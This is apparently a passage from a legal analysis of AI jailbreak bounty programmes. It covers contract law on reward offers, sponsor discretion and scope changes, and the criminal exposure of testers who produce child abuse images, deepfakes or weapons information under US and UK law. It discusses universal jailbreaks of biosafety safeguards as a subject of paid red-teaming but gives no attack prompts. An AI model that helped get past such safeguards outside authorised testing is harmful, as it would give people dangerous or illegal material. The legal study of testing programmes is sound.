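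Courts sometimes narrow an offer to fit common sense. Taken literally, the smoke-ball advertisement promised £100 to someone who caught influenza ten years after using the ball. Lord Justice Lindley and his colleagues rejected that reading and suggested several time limits, any of which would have let Mrs Carlill win. But Lord Justice Smith refused to read in a right for the company to supervise how people used the ball, because the advertisement contained no such clause. A court could likewise decide that a reasonable reader of the £20,000 offer would expect to type prompts and not to break into a server. It is less likely to add a minimum severity that the offer does not state. Courts also tend to prefer a lawful reading where the words allow one.

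The company might object that hundreds of people could claim. Judge Wood treated a similar risk in *Leonard* as evidence that Pepsi had not made an offer, since few shops would promise an unlimited supply of anything. In *Carlill*, Lord Justice Lindley said that if the company had exposed itself to a great many actions, "so much the worse for them". The cases differ because an advertisement for goods normally invites customers to place orders, while a reward notice promises to pay people for doing what it asks. The £20,000 offer is a reward notice, and the company could have capped the total payout by adding one sentence.

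### Invited programmes and signed terms

An invitation to apply for a bounty is usually not an offer of the reward. Under section 26 of the Restatement, a statement isn't an offer if the reader has reason to know that the person making it doesn't intend to conclude a deal until they have given some further agreement. Anthropic reviews applications, and both Anthropic and OpenAI require accepted testers to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Someone who was never admitted can't claim the reward by sending in a universal jailbreak.

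An admitted tester promises in the non-disclosure agreement to keep secrets, normally in return for access. The tester doesn't promise to find anything, so the reward still works like a unilateral contract. If the reward terms appear only on the public page, a court would have to look there for the company's promise. If the tester has signed a full set of rules, those rules will probably override the publicity.

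The litigation over Mike Lindell's "Prove Mike Wrong Challenge" shows how much the wording of a reward offer can matter. In 2021 Lindell, an American businessman, said he had data proving that China had interfered in the 2020 presidential election. His company advertised $5 million for proof that the data was not valid election data. The publicity promised "packet captures", or recordings of internet traffic. Robert Zeidman, a software developer, entered the challenge and signed its Official Rules, which didn't mention packet captures. He had to prove that the data "unequivocally does NOT reflect information related to the November 2020 election". Three judges chosen by Lindell's company would decide whether he had done so to "a 100% degree of certainty".

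Zeidman examined eleven files and reported that they contained neither packet data nor anything related to the election. The judges rejected his entry, so he went to arbitration, as the rules required. The arbitrators awarded him the full $5 million, reasoning that data from the election would have to be packet captures and that these files were not.

Loken (2025) wrote the Eighth Circuit opinion in *Zeidman v. Lindell Management LLC*, which overturned the award. Under Minnesota law, a court or arbitrator who finds a contract unambiguous may not use outside evidence to interpret it. Loken wrote that "[f]air or not, agreed-to contract terms may not be modified." The court held that the arbitrators had exceeded their powers because they found the rules unambiguous, then used the publicity and other evidence to add a requirement about the format of the data.

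The Eighth Circuit did not decide that Zeidman had lost the challenge. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal, as Law&Crime's *MyPillow mogul Mike Lindell will be sleeping better at night* reported. In August 2026 the trial court formally set aside the award and sent the dispute back to the same arbitrators, according to Transnational Dispute Management's *In Re Lindell Management LLC Litigation* (2026). Zeidman could still win at that point. Law&Crime's *Judge gives engineer one more shot to 'Prove Mike Wrong'* quotes Judge John Tunheim as finding "multiple ways" to interpret the rules reasonably without outside evidence. That is hard to reconcile with calling the rules unambiguous, since a contract with several reasonable meanings is normally ambiguous.

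An AI tester could easily face a reward announcement that differs from the signed rules. Suppose a sponsor announces a reward for a prompt that gets answers to five questions, but the signed rules also require each answer to give "substantial assistance" to an attacker. A tester who relies on the announcement may lose a claim for the reward. The announcement might help if the signed wording is unclear, but it is much safer to ask the sponsor to confirm in writing what earns the reward before starting.

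The Lindell rules also sent disputes to arbitration. Courts generally let an arbitrator's interpretation stand even if they think it seriously wrong. The Eighth Circuit intervened because these arbitrators had identified the applicable law and then ignored it, which is unusual. If a bounty requires arbitration, the tester will normally get only one real chance to argue about what the terms mean.

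### "First true universal jailbreak"

OpenAI's earlier bio bounties promised their top reward to the "first true universal jailbreak". The word "first" makes the offer more definite because it limits the number of winners. Judge Wood discussed an earlier case in which a shop advertised three fur coats for $1 each, "First Come First Served", and a court held that the advertisement was a binding offer. The limit also puts risk on the tester, because Section 45 may stop the sponsor from withdrawing the offer but doesn't help someone who finishes second.

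"First" could mean the first person to find the jailbreak or the first to submit it. A reasonable reader would probably take it to mean the first to submit, since the sponsor can date a submission.

The word "true" is harder to interpret. OpenAI defined success for GPT-5.5 as one prompt that got answers to all five biosafety questions, so "true" may only add emphasis. Or it might exclude a long prompt that contains five separate tricks, one for each question, and would fail on a sixth. Such a prompt would meet the literal test but would not be universal in the ordinary sense. Courts often read doubtful wording against the party that wrote it, although Lindley warned in *Carlill* against taking this too far. The tester would have a good argument but could still lose.

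OpenAI's July 2026 announcement offered the reward for "a universal jailbreak" and did not include the words "first" or "true". If the private terms are no narrower, a second tester with a different technique has a reasonable claim to another $50,000.

### When discretion makes a promise empty

OpenAI says that smaller awards "may be granted for partial wins at our discretion". This is probably not a promise. Section 2 of the Restatement defines a promise as a statement of intention that justifies the other person in understanding that its author has made a commitment, and "may" does not commit OpenAI to anything. A tester who gets answers to four of the five questions therefore probably can't sue for an award.

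Anthropic's wording is more of a commitment: "We will pay up to $35,000 per novel, universal jailbreak identified". Anthropic decides by its "sole criteria and discretion" whether a jailbreak reveals enough harmful material to count, and uses an internal rubric to set the size of the payment.

How much Anthropic has promised depends on what its discretion covers. If it could accept that a jailbreak met every criterion and still choose not to pay, its promise would be what lawyers call illusory, and courts wouldn't enforce it. The more natural reading is that the discretion covers only how Anthropic judges the harmfulness and detail of the answers. Anthropic would then have made a real promise to pay for jailbreaks that pass its assessment.

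American law implies a duty of good faith into the performance of every contract, which limits how a sponsor can use that power. When payment depends on one side's satisfaction, American courts generally require any dissatisfaction to be honest. They differ on how much the words "sole discretion" reduce the protection that good faith provides. English law has no general duty of good faith, but its courts usually imply a term that a party with contractual discretion must not use it dishonestly, arbitrarily or irrationally. Neither rule lets a judge replace the sponsor's assessment simply because the judge would have been more generous.

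A tester who disputes a low score for a jailbreak would probably lose if Anthropic's reviewers had read the submission honestly, even if the tester found a biologist who would have scored it higher. The tester would have a strong case if the reviewers gave the jailbreak a high score and a manager refused to pay because the bounty budget had run out, since the refusal had nothing to do with the jailbreak. Anthropic would also find it hard to defend a new rubric that it wrote after seeing the submission.

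"Up to $35,000" sets a maximum but no minimum. Still, Anthropic could not safely pay $1 for an excellent result, because it has said it uses a scale based on detail and accuracy. Section 33 of the Restatement requires terms certain enough for a court to identify a breach and choose a remedy. The public page alone may not meet that standard, but the rubric might if a court ordered Anthropic to produce it.

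The tester's main difficulty would be proof, because Anthropic keeps the rubric internal and a tester who receives a low award has little way of knowing whether the reviewers followed it. A sponsor could reduce this problem by giving each tester their scores and a short explanation, without revealing the biological details behind them.

Lindell's rules gave his company "sole discretion" to resolve any ambiguity in them. The arbitrators found no ambiguity, so the clause didn't affect their decision. They also reconsidered Zeidman's entry despite the opinion of the company's chosen judges. Anthropic's clause is stronger because it covers the assessment of every jailbreak, not only unclear wording.

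### Changing the scope during a programme

The GPT-5.5 bounty was still running when OpenAI announced its permanent programme on July 9, 2026. OpenAI said it would "continue to honor" that bounty's scope "as originally announced", with testing to end on July 27. The doubled reward also applied to GPT-5.5.

This was fair to testers, and section 45 suggests that OpenAI also had a legal reason to do it. If OpenAI had closed the round on July 9, a tester's rights under American law would have depended on how far the work had gone. The table assumes that the private terms gave OpenAI no right to close early.

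| Tester's position on July 9 | Likely claim after an early closure |
|---|---|
| Had submitted a prompt that met every condition | The promised reward |
| Had started testing but not succeeded | A right to continue until July 27, with payment only for success |
| Had been admitted but had only prepared | Probably none, unless a court protected the tester's reliance on the offer |
| Had applied but not been admitted | None |

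Contest law supports the first row in particular. An older American treatise, reproduced in Chest of Books' *Revocation Of Offer To Be Accepted By Doing Act Continued*, describes a prize for counting the dots in an advertisement. Once an entrant had sent in the right number, the sponsor could not change the rules to give credit for neatness. Likewise, a bounty sponsor could not add a sixth question after a tester had answered all five.

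The right in the second row is worth less than it appears. If OpenAI had cut off access, the tester would have had to prove a loss, and a tester with answers to only three of the five questions could hardly prove that they would have got the other two. English courts sometimes award damages for losing a chance at a prize, but a small chance of $50,000 may not justify the legal fees.

The GPT-5.5 offer expired on its own terms after July 27, so OpenAI didn't have to withdraw it. A tester who found a jailbreak on July 28 was too late, but one who found it on July 27 and reported it the next morning could point out that the announcement gave an end date for "testing" but not for reports.

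The higher reward did not necessarily apply to everyone. A tester who had met all the conditions in June would already have had a contract for $25,000, and the later increase would not have changed that contract. OpenAI could still have chosen to pay the difference.

The permanent programme gives OpenAI more room to change which models are in scope. It has no announced end date, and OpenAI tells researchers that it will "communicate any future changes in scope", so testers know from the start that a model may be removed. A court would probably let OpenAI remove GPT-5.6 from future testing after giving notice, even if some people were partway through their work. It would be much less likely to let OpenAI rely on that term to refuse payment for a jailbreak submitted the day before the change. A fixed notice period, such as thirty days, would make disputes less likely.

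## Outputs that the law forbids a tester to make or keep

In the £20,000 example, one tester claims the reward by submitting an image that is a crime to possess. Rewording the offer could change whether the company owes the money, but not whether the law allowed the tester to make the image, save it and email it to the company.

### Three groups of output

The results a bounty might pay for fall into three groups: policy-barred output, hazardous information and unlawful output.

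When a policy bars an output, such as the gory picture in the same example, a tester mainly needs to check the sponsor's own terms.

Hazardous information is material that could help someone cause serious harm, such as the detailed biological answers that Anthropic and OpenAI pay for. Sponsors' policies also bar it, though it is usually lawful to hold. It is a separate group because holding or sending the same text can be a crime, depending on who receives it and where the tester lives.

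Good motives don't normally make it lawful to produce or keep banned output, such as sexual images of children. The few exceptions mostly cover police work, court cases and official bodies.

### How place, intent and sharing matter

18 U.S.C. § 842(p), a federal statute on explosives and weapons of mass destruction, makes it a crime to teach or distribute information about making or using such a weapon with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to give the information to a particular person while knowing that the person plans to use it that way. A tester who gets bomb-making instructions from a chatbot and reports them to the sponsor has no such intent or knowledge. But the tester would commit a serious crime by sending the instructions to a friend who had talked about blowing up a courthouse.

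Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to help someone commit or prepare an act of terrorism, or to view it online. Prosecutors don't have to show that the person had a terrorist purpose. A tester in the UK who saves a chatbot's detailed answers about a biological weapon could therefore fall within section 58, even though saving the same answers in the US would usually be legal.

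The Manchester tester would have to rely on the defence of reasonable excuse. Academic research and journalism qualify, and other excuses can too. Once the tester points to some evidence of an excuse, the prosecution has to disprove it. An acceptance email from a bounty programme and a record of submitting results promptly would be good evidence, though a jury might be less sympathetic to someone who still had the answers a year after the programme ended.

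US export controls depend on who receives the information and where they are. The Export Administration Regulations restrict certain "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use listed items, such as some pathogens and laboratory equipment. Sending that information abroad is an export, and so is releasing it to most foreign nationals inside the US. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the technology and the country. A tester in Texas could lawfully keep a jailbroken answer containing such technology but might need a licence to send it to a teammate in Brazil.

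These regulations exempt published information, so many chatbot answers are probably exempt. The exemption is less useful if a jailbreak produces new information, and a tester who has signed a non-disclosure agreement can't publish the answer to make it exempt.

Making a sexual deepfake of an adult can also be legal in one country and illegal in another. In the US, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 generally makes it a crime to publish such an image of a real person without consent, but it doesn't punish someone who makes one and doesn't share it. In England, creating the image without consent is normally an offence. A tester who makes a fake nude image of a celebrity to show that an image model can produce one may therefore commit a crime in London, though federal law would not punish the same act in New York.

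### US federal law on sexual images of children

Sexual images of children are the hardest case because making, keeping and sending the image that proves a test succeeded may each be a separate crime.

18 U.S.C. § 2252A, one of the two federal statutes that matter most here, makes it a crime to receive, distribute or possess what it calls child pornography and courts increasingly call child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The definition covers photographs of real children being abused, ordinary photographs of real children altered to look sexual, and computer-generated images that look just like photographs of a real child. Defendants can generally escape conviction under § 2252A for wholly computer-generated images by proving that nobody used a real child to produce them.

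Prosecutors can then use 18 U.S.C. § 1466A, which makes it a crime to produce, distribute, receive or possess an obscene picture of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The picture can be a drawing or an AI image, and the child need not exist. Whether a picture is obscene depends on community standards, how offensively it depicts sexual conduct, and whether it has serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Producing such a picture carries a sentence of five to twenty years.

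An attempt carries the same penalty. A tester who asks a model for such an image may therefore have committed an offence even if the model refuses.

Prosecutors bring these cases. The Department of Justice (2026) announced that a federal jury had convicted a man from Springfield, Missouri, of receiving child pornography and using AI to produce obscene images. He was not a safety tester, but § 1466A has no separate rule for safety testers.

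### *United States v. Anderegg*

A recent appeal tested how far § 1466A applies in a person's home. Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, used the image generator Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make hundreds of realistic images of young children, many of them sexually explicit, and that he sent such images to a minor on Instagram. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with transferring them to a minor.

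The trial court dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three. On August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, agreed. Lee (2026) wrote for the court in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* that the First Amendment protected Anderegg's alleged possession of the images at home, because the government conceded that they did not depict any real child.

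The court reached that result by combining three Supreme Court decisions:

- In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man merely for having obscene films in his own home.
- In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to punish home possession of sexual images of real children, in order to protect the victims and shrink the market.
- In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it held that the reasons for banning images of real children did not justify banning images made without any.

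Anderegg's images were obscene, so the 2002 decision alone did not protect them. But they were in his home, so *Stanley* applied, and they showed no real child, so *Osborne* did not.

The government argued that offenders could use such images to groom children, that viewing them might normalise abuse, that banning them would shrink the market for real abuse images, and that realistic fakes make real abuse harder to prosecute. The judges rejected each argument because the Supreme Court had already rejected it in 2002, according to the opinion reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). They had "some misgivings" about applying a decision that predates modern image generators, but they had no power to overrule it.

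The result could change with better evidence. In 2002 the Supreme Court left room for the government to show a much stronger and more direct link between virtual images and child abuse, but the Seventh Circuit judges thought the government had only repeated its old arguments. Two of the three judges also joined a separate opinion saying further Supreme Court guidance would help them. The government's normal deadline for asking the Supreme Court to take the case is November 23, 2026, though a rehearing request or an extension would move it.

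The table summarises the position under US federal law.

| Image | Making or sharing it | Possessing it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a real child being abused | Crime | Crime |
| Ordinary photograph of a real child, altered to look sexual | Crime under the statute; the Supreme Court left its constitutionality open in 2002 | Same |
| Wholly AI-generated and obscene | Crime | Protected in the Seventh Circuit if the facts match Anderegg's; a crime under the statute elsewhere |
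| Wholly AI-generated and not obscene | Generally protected speech | Generally protected speech |

### Why the ruling barely helps testers

Suppose a tester in Chicago, working from home, asks a company's online image generator for an obscene image of a child and gets one. Obtaining the image looks like production, one of the charges that Anderegg still faces. Anderegg ran Stable Diffusion on his own laptop, but the tester would also receive the image from the company's server. According to the opinion that Law.co reproduces, a right to possess obscene material at home does not include a right to have others supply it or to move it across state lines.

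Sending the image to the sponsor would then be distribution. Only the copy on the tester's own computer resembles the possession that the court protected, and even that comparison fails if the tester is keeping the copy to submit it. Possession with intent to distribute is a separate, more serious offence. In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Hall and Carpenter (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review Eddie Seaton's conviction for that offence. They describe the image in his case as a hand-drawn cartoon on his computer that showed no real or real-looking person.

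A tester also can't be sure that an image shows nobody real. The model may have been trained on photographs of actual children, and its output may resemble one of them closely enough that the rules for altered photographs apply. The government conceded in Anderegg's case that the images showed nobody real, but another defendant could not count on that.

Someone who comes across such an image by accident while testing something else is in a better legal position, because the production offence requires knowledge. The statutes also give a defence to possession for a person who had fewer than three images, promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, and did not let anyone else see them. Bounty testers normally include their findings in their reports, but a tester who attaches such an image to a report loses this defence.

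OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), published eleven months before the Anderegg ruling, states that it is illegal in the US to red-team AI models with CSAM, "even simulated". That is too broad if it covers every fictional image, since images that are not obscene generally have constitutional protection and Anderegg has now won on home possession. It is still sensible advice for a company, which can't claim the privacy of a home for its offices. Its testers would also be producing images, not just possessing them, and nobody can reliably know in advance whether a jury will find an image obscene.

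OpenAI also immediately bans any account that requests such material and reports every request to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects these reports in the US. A bounty hunter who tested this safeguard without special arrangements would look the same as an offender and could also be banned and reported.

### The proposal for a federal safe harbour

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, wants Congress to let companies test for this failure without risking prosecution. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) sets out her case. Tens of millions of people use the big companies' models every day, and she says the people who defend those models are testing "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders can try any trick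 that works.

Companies could try to avoid the problem by testing indirectly. Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology against child abuse, suggests that a model that can draw both a child and a nude adult can combine the two. Removing one of those subjects from the training data may not make the model safe. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary results in which her team used automatic filters to remove about 94% of the training data for a concept, such as images of children. The model could still produce a combined image, such as a child wearing glasses.

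This suggests that a developer can't infer from a cleaned dataset that a model is safe. It doesn't prove that only direct testing would work, because better filtering might catch much of the remaining 6%. But someone still has to find out what the finished model will produce, and the cautious way to do that is currently slow. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, said his team had to wait for feedback from outside partners with permission to store and review the material. He also said Thorn would do more testing itself if the law were clearer.

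Mithani describes four ways the federal government could give permission:

| Route | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An act of Congress with a narrow safe harbour | Changes the law itself | Congress has to pass it |
| A public "comfort letter" from the Department of Justice | Has a precedent in the department's 2022 policy on security research | A later administration can withdraw it |
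| An executive order | Doesn't need Congress | A new president can revoke it within days |
| Private agreements between companies and the Department of Justice | Can suit one company's testing | Doesn't work for a whole industry |

Pfefferkorn prefers an act of Congress to a comfort letter, and she is right that a statute would last longer. A comfort letter would reassure a company only while the Department of Justice kept its policy, and images from last year's testing could still be evidence after the policy changed. She suggests a short bill like the REPORT Act of 2024, which required companies to preserve their reports to NCMEC for a year and passed without serious opposition. Her proposal might meet more opposition, because some in Congress see safer testing as a favour to large technology companies that they think deserve punishment.

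Federal law had no exception for testing when Mithani wrote in September 2025, and even a bill with wide support would not protect a tester until it became law.

Some states have acted on their own. Arkansas has an exception for adversarial testing in its law on possessing CSAM, but it does not bind federal prosecutors. A tester there who met every condition of the exception could still face the five-year federal minimum sentence for producing an obscene image. Because the exception is to a possession law, it also might not cover making the image or sending it to a sponsor. OpenAI has supported a New York bill that would give legal protection to companies working to detect and reduce this material, but that law would not bind federal prosecutors either.

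### UK law before the new testing defence

The UK has no comparable protection for possession at home, and *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) contrasts the two countries' approaches. The Protection of Children Act 1978 has covered "pseudo-photographs" since an amendment in 1994. In Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the solicitor Vicky Lankester explains that an image that appears to be a photograph is covered whether a camera or an AI model produced it. More obviously artificial pictures can fall under a separate offence of possessing prohibited images of children. Another solicitor, Daniel Jackson, points out that some AI images lie between the two categories and that it may be unclear which offence applies. That uncertainty gives a tester little protection, since either offence could lead to a conviction.

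English law has a defence for someone with a "legitimate reason" to possess an indecent photograph of a child, but that defence does not cover making one. Making an image can be lawful where necessary to prevent or investigate crime, and a developer might argue that safety testing prevents crime, but that argument is risky. The government's position in November 2025 was that developers could not carry out these tests. Parliament therefore created a new power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

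### Sections 111 and 112 of the Crime and Policing Act

Section 111 allows the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, to make regulations giving defences to people the minister has authorised to test technology. The UK Act uses the word "persons", which in legislation normally includes companies. Parliament did not limit the power to AI developers or child-protection charities, so a minister could in principle authorise an independent tester. If the minister authorised only a bounty sponsor, the sponsor's outside testers would be protected only if the regulations or the authorisation also covered them.

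Under section 111, the purpose of testing must be either to investigate whether someone made or adapted the technology for creating prohibited material, or to find out whether the technology could be used to create it. Examining a seized program that an offender built would serve the first purpose. Trying to get past the safeguards of an ordinary image model would serve the second.

The definition includes activities "in connection with" testing. That probably covers saving an image, reviewing it and sending it to a colleague, if the regulations give a defence to each of those acts. It is less clear whether the definition covers testing a filter that only recognises abuse images that users upload, because the tester isn't checking whether the technology can create anything.

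Section 112 lists the offences for which the minister can provide a defence. The main ones for England and Wales are:

| Subject | Listed offences |
|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Making, distributing or possessing indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs; possessing other prohibited images |
| Tools and written material | Making or possessing a child sexual abuse image-generator; possessing a paedophile manual |
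| Intimate images of adults | Sharing them; creating fake ones; asking someone to create fake ones |
| Other pornography | Possessing extreme pornographic images; possessing or publishing images of strangulation or suffocation |
| Publishing and sending | Publishing an obscene article; sending indecent messages over a public network |

Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own lists, and the minister can change any of the lists by regulations. Chatbot testers can have this problem too, because the paedophile-manual offence applies to manuals, which may consist entirely of text.

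The testing defence, which Parliament designed around obscenity and sexual images, does not cover section 58 of the Terrorism Act. A tester in the UK who kept a model's answers about biological weapons would still depend on the defence of reasonable excuse, even if the minister had authorised the same tester to examine image models. This gap affects the highest-paying jailbreak bounties, which are about biology.

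### Conditions, penalties and the missing regulations

Under section 111, the minister can attach conditions to an authorisation and can vary, suspend or withdraw it. Regulations may make it an offence to break the conditions, punishable only by a fine. Depending on how the regulations are written, a tester who breaks a condition might also lose the defence and face prosecution for the image itself, which would be far worse than the fine. The minister can charge fees to recover the cost of running the scheme, and a high fee could deter small research groups.

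The power to make regulations took effect on June 29, 2026, but it protects nobody until the minister makes regulations and then authorises someone under them. According to the UK Government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), both Houses of Parliament must approve a draft of the regulations before the minister can make them (the draft affirmative procedure). The government does not appear to have made any regulations by November 20, 2026. Until it does, testers in the UK face the same legal risk as before the Act.

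The risk may soon increase. Section 72 of the Act creates the image-generator offence, which was not yet in force in late August 2026. It will apply in England and Wales to making, possessing or supplying anything "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" sexual abuse images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years. A "thing" includes information in electronic form, so a prompt written specifically to get these images out of a model seems to be covered, even if the writer never ran it.

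A universal jailbreak is a harder case. If its author wrote it to get answers about biology and it only happens to work for making abuse images, the author did not make it "for use" in creating those images, at least on the natural reading. That argument is weaker if the author knows that the jailbreak works on an image model and adjusts the wording to make it work better.

A sponsor that receives such a prompt could also commit the offence. A person who was sent an image-generator without asking for it has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A company that had publicly offered £20,000 for a way to produce "any image our policy bans" would struggle to show that it had not asked for one. It might instead rely on the defence for acts done to prevent or investigate crime, but it would have to prove that purpose. If the company committed the offence, any director who consented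 to it would also be guilty.

### Would a testing exception shelter offenders?

Mithani reports a fear that offenders could exploit any exception by posing as trust and safety workers, the staff who deal with abuse on online services, to generate images legally. The fear is reasonable, because if the law simply exempted anyone who was "testing AI safety", a person caught with a thousand images could claim to be a researcher, and the police would have to work out whether it was true.

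Pfefferkorn proposes limiting immunity to a company's employees and people under contract with it. Prosecutors could then ask the company whether the person worked there and what the job involved, which would stop a stranger from inventing a research project after an arrest. The rule alone would not stop a company from hiring an offender or an employee from taking copies home, so limits on what testers may do matter as much as limits on who may test.

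The UK approach deals with this better, at least on paper. Before testing starts, the minister decides who may test, so a defendant without authorisation can't use the defence. Conditions could require testers to work on a secure computer, log every prompt and delete the images by a fixed date. An employee who kept a private collection would be breaking those conditions and could hardly describe it as testing. How well this works will depend on what the regulations contain and whether anyone inspects the testers.

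Both approaches leave out most bounty hunters. Under Pfefferkorn's proposal, someone who answered a public offer would probably have no suitable contract with the company. A tester in an invited programme does sign a confidentiality agreement, but whether that would be enough depends on how Congress worded the exception. If it were enough, a company could extend immunity to hundreds of people by sending them a form, which would bring back the original objection.

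The exclusion has a drawback, because open contests find talented people whom a company would never have hired, such as the Melbourne lawyer who did so well in the Gray Swan Arena. For abuse images, the exclusion still seems justified. Few people need to produce them, admitting the wrong person would cause severe harm, and outside testers can look for many of the same weaknesses with lawful stand-in tasks.

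A UK authorisation would also apply only in the UK. Most of the large sponsors are American companies, and if an authorised tester in London sent an obscene image to a sponsor's server in California, both could face charges under § 1466A, the tester for distributing the image and the sponsor for receiving it. The UK minister has no power to grant a defence to either charge, so an authorised tester would have to keep the images in the UK and tell the American sponsor only what went wrong.

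## Offers whose literal terms call for unlawful conduct

A tester who commits a crime to win the £20,000 could still sue the company for the money. A court would first ask what the offer means, and then whether the law allows it to enforce an agreement with that meaning. It may find the meaning clear and still be unable to enforce the agreement. Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reproduces an example from the official comments to the Restatement, in which an employer owes the legal minimum wage even though the agreement clearly sets a lower one.

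The order matters most to testers who have done nothing wrong. The tester with the gory picture collects the money if the court decides that the offer covers only lawful images. If the court decides that it covers every image the policy bans, the company can argue that its offer was illegal and unenforceable.

### The preference for a lawful reading

Under section 203(a) of the Restatement, courts prefer an interpretation that gives every term "a reasonable, lawful, and effective meaning" to one that leaves part of the agreement unlawful. The reasoning is that people usually intend their agreements to be legal. Section 1643 of the California Civil Code goes further and requires courts to interpret a contract in a way that makes it lawful if they can do so without violating the parties' intention.

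The leading federal example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Walsh v. Schlecht* (1977). Tom Walsh, a building contractor in Oregon, had agreed with a carpenters' union to pay 96 cents into trust funds for each hour of carpentry. If he hired a subcontractor who had not joined the agreement, he had to either make the subcontractor join or himself pay the contributions for the hours its carpenters worked. He did neither, and the funds' trustees sued. Walsh replied that the clause was illegal because the subcontractor's carpenters could not receive benefits from the funds, and federal labour law prohibited payments on behalf of such workers.

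In *Walsh v. Schlecht*, eight of the nine justices ruled against Walsh. Justice Brennan wrote that the clause could also mean that Walsh had to pay an amount measured by the hours of the subcontractor's carpenters, with the benefits going only to eligible workers, which was lawful. He wrote that courts should not treat ambiguous wording as illegal where it "lends itself to a logically acceptable construction" that is legal. Justice White, dissenting, thought the words meant payments on behalf of the subcontractor's workers. The majority therefore did not need the lawful reading to be the most obvious one.

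Walsh tried to escape a debt by arguing that his own contract was illegal. A sponsor would be doing much the same if it refused to pay for a gory picture because its offer also covered criminal images.

English courts have a similar preference. In *Waugh v Morris* (1873), a shipowner agreed to carry French hay to London, and neither side knew the government had banned landing it there. The customer moved the hay to another ship and sent it abroad. The shipowner could still sue for the delay, because the contract required only delivery alongside the ship. The In-House Lawyer's *Illegality in contracts* cites the case for the rule that parties can save a contract if they can perform it legally within its terms.

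In the more recent *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019), the UK Supreme Court said that it would choose a valid meaning over an invalid one only if the valid meaning was realistic. An executive's contract barred her from being "interested" in a competing business for six months after she left. She argued that this stopped her from owning even a few shares in a competitor, which made the restriction too wide to be valid. The court agreed that "interested" included owning shares, so it could not save the clause by interpretation. Instead, it deleted the offending words and enforced the rest.

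Testers often live in a different country from the sponsor, and disputes between them may go to international arbitration. Trans-Lex, a database of principles for cross-border contracts, includes the same preference for a lawful meaning when a term is in doubt.

### Applying the preference to the £20,000 offer

The argument for a lawful reading of the offer is:

1. The words "any image our policy bans" cover some images that are lawful to make and some that are not.
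2. A reasonable reader would take the company to be inviting only the lawful ones.
3. So an unlawful image does not earn the reward, and a lawful one does.

The first premise is true of this company's policy, which bans gore and sexual images of children, but it would be false of an offer that nobody could satisfy without committing a crime.

The second premise is plausible because most readers know that a company can let testers ignore its own usage policy but not the criminal law. Someone who sees a company inviting people to break its own rules therefore has little reason to think that it is also inviting them to commit crimes. The official comments to section 203 add that people often use general language without noticing that it needs an exception, as seems to have happened with "any image".

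Sexual images of children are the failure a responsible company would most want to hear about, but wanting to know whether a model can produce them is different from asking strangers to produce them. A reasonable reader would also expect the company to mention official permission if it had arranged any, rather than leave testers to assume it.

A stronger reply is that the offer isn't ambiguous, because "any" has no exceptions. The rule in *Walsh* was about ambiguous wording, and most American states follow the text of a written contract when its meaning is clear. Under the official comments, the preference in section 203 applies "only in choosing among reasonable interpretations", and a court might say that the offer has only one.

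Section 202 of the Restatement helps answer this objection because it gives great weight to the parties' main purpose. Under its comments, a court can use that purpose to work out which meanings are reasonably possible without first finding an ambiguity, and may even modify explicit wording to fit a purpose the parties share. The purpose here is to find out whether the safeguards fail, and a gory picture can show that they do. The narrower meaning is therefore reasonable, and section 203(a) gives a reason to choose it. This argument is weaker in states whose courts refuse to look beyond clear words.

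The tester might then rely on the rule that courts interpret unclear wording against whoever wrote it, which section 206 of the American Law Institute's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts* states as a general preference. In *Joyner v. Adams* (1987, reproduced by Open Casebook), a North Carolina trial court used the rule to decide for a landlord in a dispute over a property developer's lease. The appeals court reversed because both sides knew the property business and had negotiated the clause closely. The rule mainly protects people who had no say in the wording.

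Bounty testers usually have no say in the terms, so *Joyner* would not help the company. But section 206 applies only when choosing between reasonable meanings, and paying people to commit crimes may not be a reasonable meaning. Even if it were, a tester who persuaded the court that the company had promised to pay for a crime would defeat their own claim by showing that the promise was illegal. The rule is much more useful to the tester with the gory picture if the company claims that it meant only serious failures.

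The company's opponents could also object that the court is rewriting a clear bargain by adding the word "lawful". Judges should deal directly with a contract that offends public policy, according to the official comments, "rather than by spurious interpretation". The Eighth Circuit's decision on Mike Lindell's $5 million challenge also supports the objection. The court overturned an award because the arbitrators had added a requirement to unambiguous rules.

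This objection succeeds against an offer that explicitly calls for something illegal. It is weaker against general words, which courts have narrowed before, as when the judges put a time limit on the smoke-ball promise. Lindell's arbitrators relied on outside evidence, whereas a court considering the £20,000 offer would apply a presumption that people intend to make lawful contracts.

The argument for a lawful reading therefore seems right for this offer, but "lawful" needs a limit. For example, a student whose visa forbids self-employment may break immigration law by producing the gory picture to win the prize. A reasonable reader would take the offer to exclude images that are a crime to make, but would probably not take it to exclude everyone who broke some other rule while competing. Whether the student can collect the prize depends on the illegality doctrine, the rules by which courts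 refuse, limit or allow claims connected with unlawful conduct.

### When American courts refuse to enforce an agreement

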